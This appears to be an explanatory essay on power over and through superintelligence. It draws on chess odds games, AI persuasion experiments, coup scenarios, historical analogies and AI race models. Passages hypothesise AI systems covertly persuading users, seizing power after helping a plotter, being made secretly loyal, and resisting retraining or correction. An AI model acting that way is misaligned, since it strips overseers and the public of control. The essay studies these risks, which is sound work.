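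Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, has played three matches against the chess program Leela. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew the match in bullet chess, with about a minute per player, when the program played without its queen. He then lost two matches of blitz, with about three minutes per player, in which the program played first without a knight and then without a rook.

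Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in which the program started each game without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. The first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games would win $300. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead over 30 games, and he had a losing score on his first day.

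| Program gave up | Human's time | Opponent | Program–human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 9½–4½ |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Xiong | 14–20 |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Felix Xie, international master | 32–25 |
| Rook | 90 minutes | 17 players in Jerusalem | 22–9 |

The last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The humans, mostly strong club players and masters, each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The program ran on one home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen of them at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on one website's measure of accuracy.

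Humans did much better with more time. When starting without a rook, the program performed at a rating of about 2900 in blitz but only 2300 in the slow games. Leela Chess Zero estimates that an international master could score evenly against it at that handicap in slow chess. So part of the program's advantage in blitz comes from how quickly people have to respond. People would do better against an AI if they could take a week over each decision, but an AI that could set the pace would have no reason to give them that long.

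It also matters whether a program is designed to exploit people's mistakes. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes games between an amateur rated about 1100 and Stockfish, one of the strongest ordinary programs. The amateur won 2% of the games when Stockfish played without a rook, about half when it played without two bishops and 90% when it played without its queen. A reader suggested in a comment that Stockfish lost these games because it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, which is little use in a position that is already lost. Leela's special versions are designed to play against strong but fallible opponents, so they keep the game complicated until the opponent makes an error.

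Chess is a poor guide to real conflict in other ways, some of which favour the AI and some the humans. No amount of skill lets a lone king deliver checkmate, and an AI that nobody had connected to anything might be in a similar position. But unlike a chess player, who can't acquire new pieces from outside the game, an AI could earn money, rent more computers and build on each small gain. The players in Jerusalem weren't allowed to unplug the computer or bring in an army.

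Humans might also need only a draw, if all they had to do was keep an AI from taking over. Leela Chess Zero reports that players found draws fairly easy to get, since the program would usually accept a repeated position while it was far behind. But humans would have to keep drawing against an AI, and a single loss might be permanent.

Finally, unlike chess pieces, people can change sides, so an AI might not need to defeat its opponents if it could persuade them to agree with it.

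### Influence over people

AI is already more persuasive than expert humans, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win £1,000.

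The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the debaters by about 8 points more. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, their effect rose to about 10 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader in these first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

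The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and a minute and a half per message, like the debaters, it lost its advantage and only tied with them. Hackenburg and colleagues think this happened because it made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

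In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7. The effects faded over time. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect was down to about 2 points and the humans' was undetectable. About four and a half months after the donation conversations, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

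People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation on the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens without that agreement. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the topic naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. A third group received neither treatment.

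Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The chatbot had few chances to persuade the covert group, and 40% of them never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did have one changed their opinions little, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

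The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the effect of the open conversation was measured immediately, whereas some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the time their effect was measured. But even among people whose conversations had given the AI a chance to raise the topic in the last day, the covert effect was less than a third as large. So the two studies are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when someone chooses to discuss a subject with it, but has little effect when it has to raise the subject during a conversation about something else.

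AI persuades best in long conversations, such as those a minister has when discussing every decision with an assistant. An AI seeking power might therefore do better to concentrate on a few important people than to work on the whole public. People's rank would then determine how hard the AI tried to persuade them. In an interview that Koçak and colleagues analyse, LeCun predicts that everyone will have their own AI assistant, which will block persuasive AIs as a spam filter blocks junk mail. That would work only if the assistant was loyal to its user and at least as capable as the attacker.

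The assistant's maker would also gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a political contest used the same AI, the company supplying it could sway the result by deciding which positions the AI would argue for.

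## Could some humans rule through a superintelligence?

The argument from relative status assumes that no human directs the AI. If someone did, and the AI reliably obeyed, that person would have the use of all its abilities, and the gap between them and everyone else would be wider than any in history. The argument for this rival view runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence could do far more than any person, company or army.
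2. It would reliably obey some person or small group.
3. Nobody else would have anything to match it.
4. So that person or group could override everyone else.
5. So rank among humans would matter more than ever.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook. Suppose three people have 3, 2 and 1 units of power. If each gets an AI that multiplies their power by 1,000, they have 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 units, and their relative power is unchanged. If only the weakest gets one, that person has 1,000 units against the others' 3 and 2. An obedient AI could therefore overturn the existing ranking as easily as widen the gaps in it. The elite's present rank would matter mainly because it could help them get control of the AI, and an engineer with the right access might be better placed to do that than a president.

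The AI would not have to rebel for some humans to rule through it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power a superintelligence would confer, and that people have wrongly dismissed the risk of catastrophe because they find a rogue AI implausible.

### Dominance, extinction and replacement

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort experts' expectations into three doctrines. Experts who hold the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all rivals. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of the system and then die out or permanently lose its power. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the basic order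 of states and markets.

The dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. They even agree that people could not restrain a superintelligence that had the wrong aims. Amadori and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether its operators will have a reliable way of keeping it under control by the time they build it. The doctrines have very different consequences for rank:

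| Doctrine | Who controls the strongest AI | Rank among humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Whoever builds it first | One group towers over everyone else |
| Extinction | Nobody | Ends with humanity, or no longer affects the future |
| Replacement | Many owners and users | Survives, perhaps with wider gaps |

The dominance doctrine relies on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose one country is three months ahead of another. If AI systems double in capability every year, the leader's systems are about 19% more capable. If they double every month, the same lead makes the leader's systems eight times as capable. The leader might use that advantage to develop weapons and defences that made even a nuclear-armed rival helpless. But the rival would be only three months from reaching the same level, so the lead would be decisive only if the leader stopped the rival or pulled further ahead in that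 time. A rival that stole or copied the leader's system could catch up sooner.

These doctrines are less opposed than their names suggest, since someone can consistently think that all three outcomes are possible. Dario Amodei appears under the dominance doctrine for writing that democracies could turn an early lead into a durable advantage, and under the replacement doctrine for his essay about AI curing diseases in a world still made of states and markets. He has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, counting both misuse and AIs that go wrong by themselves.

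The dominance doctrine also usually treats a country as a single actor. A United States victory in the race would not settle which Americans gave the AI its orders. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system turns it against their own government.

### LeCun's bosses

LeCun pictures AIs as brilliant staff who can obey people without dominating them. At a public discussion in 2025, reported by Entrepreneur, he predicted that everyone would have a team of superintelligent AIs and that "we're going to be their boss". In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he predicts that people will manage AI agents instead of other people, so they'll need a sense of strategy and direction more than skill at managing human staff.

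If everyone had an equally good staff of AI agents, premise 3 of the argument would be false, and nobody could use AI to rule the rest. AI might even narrow gaps in ability, since Axios notes that it may help entry-level workers improve more than experienced ones. But even if "everyone is a boss" and every agent is perfectly loyal and equally clever, someone who could afford a million agents would have a large advantage over someone who could afford ten.

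Directing cleverer staff requires some way to judge their work. A hospital director who can't perform surgery can still see whether patients survive. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a case where judging is much harder, from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company, has no trusted adult to ask, and must hire an adult to run both the company and the child's life. The child can legally hire anyone but can't tell a good candidate from one who is merely good at pleasing children. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the child has formal authority, but whoever gets the job will have most of the real authority.

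Cotra's child heir and LeCun's boss differ in what they can judge. A person who asks an AI to design a cheaper battery might be like the boss, because anyone can test a battery, but the same person might be like the child when asking how to reorganise a country over fifty years.

### Coups that need few people

An AI could help someone seize power without being superintelligent or obeying anyone for long. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that this is a serious danger. Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse to help. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to take power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter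 might need almost nobody's consent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways some humans could rule through a superintelligence. A head of state or the head of an AI company could replace staff with AIs loyal to him personally. Someone could make AIs secretly loyal to one person while they appeared to serve an institution. A small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would give it better strategy and propaganda than anyone trying to stop it. In the extreme case, one person might have the help of millions of superintelligent AIs. Davidson and his coauthors consider leaders of AI projects the greatest danger, because those leaders are best placed to do these things.

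This strengthens the case that rank matters before a superintelligence exists. The plotter's country doesn't need a runaway lead over other countries, and the plotter's AI needs to obey for only a few days or weeks. However, an army of AIs helps a plotter only if people have already let AIs do the army's work and those AIs would take part in a coup. Human soldiers can protect the public by refusing to take part, because they decide for themselves what they'll do. An AI that also refused unlawful orders would offer similar protection.

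A successful coup might not leave the plotter in charge. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter must trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use humans to keep it in check. An AI with its own aims could let the plotter get rid of everyone who might have resisted the AI, then keep power for itself. If it handed power to the plotter instead, that would be good evidence that it was aligned with the plotter, but everyone else would still be under the plotter's rule.

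### The slow executive

Ruling through an AI requires it to obey for much longer than seizing power through it does. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, doubts that anyone could keep a superintelligence obedient for long. His paper *Control Inversion* argues that AI will increasingly absorb human power instead of granting it, so whoever won a race to build superintelligence would lose control of it.

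In *Import AI 435*, Clark finds the paper's main analogy quite persuasive. In it, a chief executive lives at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. An hour-long meeting takes 50 company hours, and while the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company runs for more than two weeks. The employees mean well, but they can't wait for every answer, so they find ways to decide things without the executive, and eventually the company runs itself.

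Suppose the executive works eight hours a day and spends ten minutes on each decision. The executive makes 48 decisions a day, while 50 days pass for the company, so the executive makes about one decision per company day. If the company has 1,000 employees who each make ten decisions per company day, together they make 10,000.

Someone who makes few decisions can still have a lot of power. A prime minister makes only a tiny fraction of a government's decisions. An executive's power depends on whether the company would change course if they changed their mind. An executive who takes a week to decide whether to close a factory still has power over its workers, provided the factory still exists when they decide and employees carry out the decision.

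The executive could also order the company to wait. Some things would have to wait anyway, since fast thinking doesn't make concrete set or crops grow any sooner. Waiting would do a ruler the most harm during a race with rival powers. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks what becomes of warfare when generals must either constantly defer to AI or give the enemy a decisive advantage. A ruler who had already defeated every rival could safely be slow, if the AI was still willing to wait.

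### Would aligned aims make the gap harmless?

Aguirre argues that even if a superintelligence were perfectly aligned, the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make human control impossible or meaningless. He is answering the objection that a fast and brilliant staff is no threat if it wants exactly what the boss wants.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores a similar problem without relying on speed. He imagines humans who sincerely serve ants, and assumes that the ants somehow arranged this. In one version, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, as the ants would wish. But they never study disease, because ants have no concept of it, and a fungus wipes out colony after colony.

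Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters start breeding anteaters to kill. If humans may only give advice, they can't explain infection to an ant. If they may only take actions that ants recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal. In the last and most ambitious version, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do, and decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

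A human ruler could face the same choice. If the AI did only what the ruler understood, most of its extra ability would go unused, and a rival who gave an AI more freedom might win. If it acted on its own interpretation of the ruler's wishes, that interpretation would determine most of what happened. The ruler might be delighted with the results but have little control over them. In Barry's terms, the ruler would then be more lucky than powerful, unless the AI would change course if the ruler's wishes changed.

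Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match someone's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as that person's goals change. A dictator might build a statically aligned AI at 50 to conquer his neighbours, then want peace at 70. The AI would continue the conquest he used to want, and he would have no more power to stop it than his neighbours did.

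Conitzer's comparison may exaggerate the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Humans can follow explanations of things they couldn't have discovered, and a patient can choose between two treatments without knowing any chemistry. Conitzer himself suggests that many people working on alignment imagine an AI much closer to humans than humans are to ants. A ruler's instructions to such an AI could remain meaningful for a long time.

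Even in Conitzer's extreme case, it matters whose aims the AI serves. If humans loved ants, anteaters would do much worse than ants, although neither species would direct anything. Similarly, if a superintelligence served one family's interests forever, that family could be far better off than everyone else without understanding how or why.

### Tlaxcala and the Spanish

There is no historical case of people ruling through a superior intelligence, but there are many of a weaker party trying to use a stronger one. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, cites Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs as a case in which small advantages let "a tiny coalition" redirect a civilisation. But the coalition that besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 was large, with tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers and only about a thousand Spaniards.

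Many of those soldiers came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from trade in salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he arrived in 1519, then made an alliance with him. He suffered heavy losses when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan the next year, and the Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed what remained of his force. Instead, they sheltered him and helped him return.

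The Tlaxcalans got much of what they wanted from their alliance with the Spanish. Charles Gibson's *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952) describes how the Spanish crown gave the city a coat of arms, allowed the Tlaxcalans to govern themselves through their own council, and promised never to hand the province to a private lord. Some of this self-government lasted until Mexico became independent in 1821. But the crown imposed taxes and labour demands that the Tlaxcalans thought their service had excused them from, and they had to keep petitioning it to respect their privileges. One of their rulers, Maxixcatzin, died of smallpox within about a year of the alliance. Cortés had a leading opponent of the alliance, Xicotencatl the Younger, hanged in 1521. Epidemics killed most of the population over the following century.

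The Tlaxcalans rose above other indigenous peoples, while indigenous people as a whole lost power to Spain. Allies of a superintelligence could likewise rise above other people while humanity lost control, but probably on worse terms, because the superintelligence might not keep needing them. Spain still needed the Tlaxcalans after 1521. The crown used them as soldiers and, in 1591, sent several hundred Tlaxcalan families north to settle a dangerous frontier, rewarding them with noble status and the right to carry arms.

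### Mir Jafar and the East India Company

Mir Jafar, a military commander in Bengal, did much worse out of his alliance. In 1757 he conspired with Robert Clive of the British East India Company against the nawab, Bengal's ruler. Clive had about 3,000 men at the battle of Plassey and the nawab had perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar held back his part of the nawab's army. The Company made him nawab in return for enormous payments to itself and its officers, including £234,000 to Clive.

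Mir Jafar couldn't keep up the payments. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who proved too independent. It restored Mir Jafar in 1763, and he died in 1765 after a total of about five years on the throne. Later that year the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Mir Jafar's descendants kept a title and a pension for more than a century, but no real power. The Jagat Seths, bankers who had backed the plot against the old nawab, fared worse, because Mir Qasim had two of them killed.

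Mir Jafar's failure shows that a title gives its holder little power when a stronger party can take it back and has several other candidates. A politician who held office only because an AI preferred them would be in the same position. Mir Jafar's case doesn't show that an obedient AI would betray its master, because the Company never obeyed him.

The Company's directors in London had a problem much like the slow executive's, because a letter took around six months to reach Bengal. They often objected to expensive wars that their officers had already fought. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the Company as an example of a body with narrow commercial goals that drifted into governing. Britain eventually regained control because the Company needed a charter and, by 1772, a government loan. Parliament used that leverage to regulate it in 1773, and the crown took over its territories in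 1858. Slow superiors could therefore regain control of a fast agent that depended on them, but they would have much less chance with one that could support itself.

### Kings without power

The Merovingian kings of the Franks are a well-known case of rulers whose servants replaced them. Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, describes the last of them as having long hair, a flowing beard and a single modest estate. The king received ambassadors and gave them answers he had been taught, as if they were his own, while the mayor of the palace did everything else.

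Einhard had reasons to exaggerate, since Charlemagne's father had taken the throne from the king Einhard was mocking. Ian Wood argues in *The Merovingian Kingdoms 450–751* (1994) that some of the later kings had more authority than Einhard suggests. Childebert III, who died in 711, gave court judgments against the mayor's family. The kings probably lost their power gradually over several decades, and contemporaries may have found it hard to say when it was gone.

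The mayors kept kings for so long because the Franks recognised only Merovingians as royal. In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on the throne, and his enemies had Grimoald killed. Charles Martel later governed for several years with no king. His son Pepin, a century after Grimoald, prepared more carefully by asking the pope whether a man with no power should be called king. The pope said no.

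Humans might keep their offices under a superintelligence if courts, banks and armies accepted orders only with a human signature. They might remain in office even after the system stopped needing that signature, because an AI might have no interest in titles, unlike the Frankish mayors of the palace, who wanted to be kings. In Japan, shoguns governed in the emperor's name for most of the period from 1192 to 1868 without abolishing the throne. Human figureheads could last even longer, but their survival would be little evidence that humans ruled.

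A figurehead can also have formal powers that look real. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. As *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts, more than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, while most of the directors who had opposed him departed. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but the company depended on people who wanted him back. An organisation that depended on an AI for most of its work could similarly struggle to dismiss it, even if the AI did not resist.

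### Would owning the machines be enough?

People might hope to keep power over AI by owning it, as shareholders own a company. Rudolf Laine expects capital to matter more than ever once AI can do most human work. Today, money can't reliably buy exceptional results, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often uninterested in money. Jeff Bezos founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and funded it better for most of its history, but SpaceX far outperformed it. If the best engineer were an AI, anyone with enough computers could run thousands of copies, so money would buy results more reliably.

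Laine also expects people without capital to lose their influence. Most people have bargaining power because someone needs their work. He and Luke Drago compare a country that lives off AI to one that lives off oil, where rulers can neglect their people's education and freedom because the rulers' income doesn't depend on them. They call this the "intelligence curse", an argument Amadori and colleagues also discuss. Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect, since Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found any.

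Beren Millidge thinks that owning capital would not keep humans in charge. When industrialisation began, European aristocrats owned most of the land and dominated politics, so they should have been well placed to buy the railways and factories. But most of the new wealth went to newcomers, who understood the new industries better. Human investors might likewise find it hard to tell which parts of an AI economy were worth buying, and the AIs running a firm would know far more about it than its owners.

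Small losses to newcomers would add up. If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they fall below half after 69 rounds. If they lose 20% each time, they fall below half after four. In an economy where new industries replaced old ones every few months, either could happen within one person's lifetime.

The historical change was slower than this suggests. W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, over a century after industrialisation began. Some had coal under their fields or owned land in growing cities. Cheap American grain and wider voting rights caused much of their decline after that. The newcomers who overtook them were people, who could own property and vote. If the law didn't let AIs own anything, what the old investors lost would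 go to other humans, at least on paper.

Laine expects capital to preserve rank among humans, and Millidge predicts that humans as a group won't stay in charge. Both can be right. Suppose humans own the whole economy, worth 100 units, and the richest person has a hundred times as much as the poorest. Later the economy is worth 100,000 units, of which humans own 1,000 in the same proportions. Humans are ten times richer, and the richest still has a hundred times as much as the poorest, but together they own only 1% of the economy and are no longer in charge. Whether an AI would respect even that 1% is a separate question.

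### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

An AI that doesn't obey anyone may take power for itself, but someone may use an obedient AI to take power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that work on alignment therefore tends to reduce one danger while increasing the other. A would-be tyrant can't carry out a long plan with an AI that keeps pursuing something else, so an AI becomes more useful to him as it gets better at following instructions.

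An example with invented numbers shows how the two dangers combine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence will obey its operators. If it disobeys, there is a 50% chance that it takes over. If it obeys, there is a 20% chance that the operators use it to dominate everyone else. The total chance of catastrophe is 25% + 10% = 35%. If better methods raise the chance of obedience to 90%, the chance of AI takeover falls to 5% and the chance of misuse rises to 18%, for a total of 23%. Raising the chance of obedience would instead increase the total if the operators of an obedient AI were more likely to cause a catastrophe than a disobedient AI.

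Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that the trade-off isn't inevitable. It depends largely on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that served every being whose interests matter morally would have no one outside that group to sacrifice. Static alignment should also make misuse harder, because an AI that won't follow changed orders is less useful for a scheme that keeps changing. But for the same reason, such an AI is more likely to end up at odds with the people it was supposed to serve.

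A broad target might not stay broad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the techniques for giving an AI its makers' intended aims can also replace those aims with others. A government could order a company to retrain its AI, or the company's leaders could decide to do so themselves. An AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might prevent this, since it would be cleverer than the people trying to retrain it. But it could also refuse its makers when they were trying to correct a mistake.

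An AI might follow orders well enough to help a dictator take over a country, but not well enough for him to stay in control afterwards. The AI would then end up with the power he had taken from everyone else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about measures aimed at the people building AI. Weaker competition between companies or countries should reduce both dangers, because it would leave more time to get the system's aims right and make secrecy or emergency powers harder to justify. But it requires people who each hope to control a superintelligence to give up some of their chance of doing so.

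## When is it worth trying to control a superintelligence?

Anyone who tries to build and direct a superintelligence might gain more power than anyone in history, or might build something nobody controls. Staying out is risky too, because a rival might build it instead. Whether it is worth trying depends on how likely these outcomes are and how good or bad the person considers each one. Someone who mainly wants to be ahead of other people may decide differently from someone who mainly wants to stay alive.

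### Racing against people one dislikes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

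A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care whose AI succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that one is ahead by 0.25 in capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.25. The follower would then have almost a 25% chance of success, whereas it gets nothing from losing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.25, so that the follower couldn't win even without precautions. The leader then wins the race, with a 75% chance of disaster. If enmity were only 0.5, the follower would have less reason to overtake, and the leader could keep a safety level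 of 0.5.

The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely here when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, to the surprise of Armstrong and colleagues, when they know where they stand. A team that knows it is behind can win only by taking risks, but one that doesn't know its position has an average chance of winning and therefore something to lose by being reckless.

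The model uses enmity to represent how much teams care about rank. Enmity would be low between two companies that each expected the other to use a superintelligence decently, and high between two that cared only about beating each other. Armstrong and colleagues mention that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave such teams out. They also assume that every team races, although a government or company can decide not to, and later models include that choice.

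### The Manhattan trap

A common argument for racing to build superintelligence is that if we don't build it, our rivals will. As *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, this treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer neither side racing to both racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject this description in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their country's survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

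The first danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project's data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy wouldn't solve this. If spies could steal the research, the rival would keep up, and if they couldn't, it would have more reason to attack. The second danger is loss of control, since an AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers' army. It would probably gain such a lead only by improving very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. The third danger is that even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people directing it power over their own country, which might end democracy there.

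Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that is sure its rival will hold back should hold back too, because 10 is more than 2. If it is sure its rival will race, it should race, because 1 is more than 0.

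With these scores, holding back can be the better choice even for a country that has very little trust in its rival. If the probability that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation.

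But these scores are assumptions, and the conclusion depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9.5, a country would need to be at least 67% sure that its rival wouldn't race before it held back too. If it were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour racing presumably think that winning alone would be worth a great deal, so the underlying disagreement is about how dangerous winning would be.

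The scores might also differ between a country and its leaders. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a drawback of winning. It would be one for most citizens, but it might be the main attraction for whoever expected to give the AI its orders. A country could therefore be in a trust dilemma while its president was in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman give another example in which a government that cares only about national survival would choose to race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it chooses the 10% risk by building one.

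The choice is different if the government thinks loss of control would be worse than Chinese dominance, for instance because everyone might die. If a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back is better when loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

An agreement to hold back would also need a way to detect cheating. Arms control often fails because inspections reveal too little to prove that a country is complying, or so much that they expose its other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detection because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which are visible from outside. They concede that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a large data centre is training a superintelligence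 or answering ordinary customers' questions.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad loss of control would have to be for a country to prefer a pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Their model has two countries and four variables:

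- The capability gap is how far one country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability.

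Each of the two countries either races or pauses. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. The four variables determine which of four "worlds" the countries end up in. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each wants to do whatever the other does, as in Katzke and Futerman's game. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

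For two equally capable countries, their formulas give the following results.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if C is | Each copies the other if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

When the winner takes everything and luck matters little, a pause can hold if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But each country will pause regardless of what the other does only if losing control is almost nine times as bad. Between those two thresholds, whether each country pauses depends on what it expects the other to do.

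When two countries are unequal, the follower has to fear loss of control much more than the leader does before it will pause. Suppose the follower has a 12% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing against a leader that has paused raises that chance to 38%. The leader will pause whatever the follower does if C is above about 1.4, but the follower will join the pause only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values the countries are in Subversion, where the leader pauses and the follower races.

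The 15% is a rough judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers surveyed weren't estimating the risk from a country that wins a race after cutting corners, and that risk could be much higher or lower.

The model's pause also differs from a real ban, because it amounts to developing a superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. In the equations, one of the two countries always ends up with a superintelligence, even if both pause, and a country that paused never loses control of it. A country that doubted whether any amount of care could make a superintelligence safe would find slow development less attractive and a permanent ban more attractive.

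Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely, because polls, open letters and government summits suggest that people increasingly fear losing control. Much of this evidence concerns how likely people think a catastrophe is, whereas C is how bad it would be. Both are reasons to pause, but the model fixes the probability at 15%.

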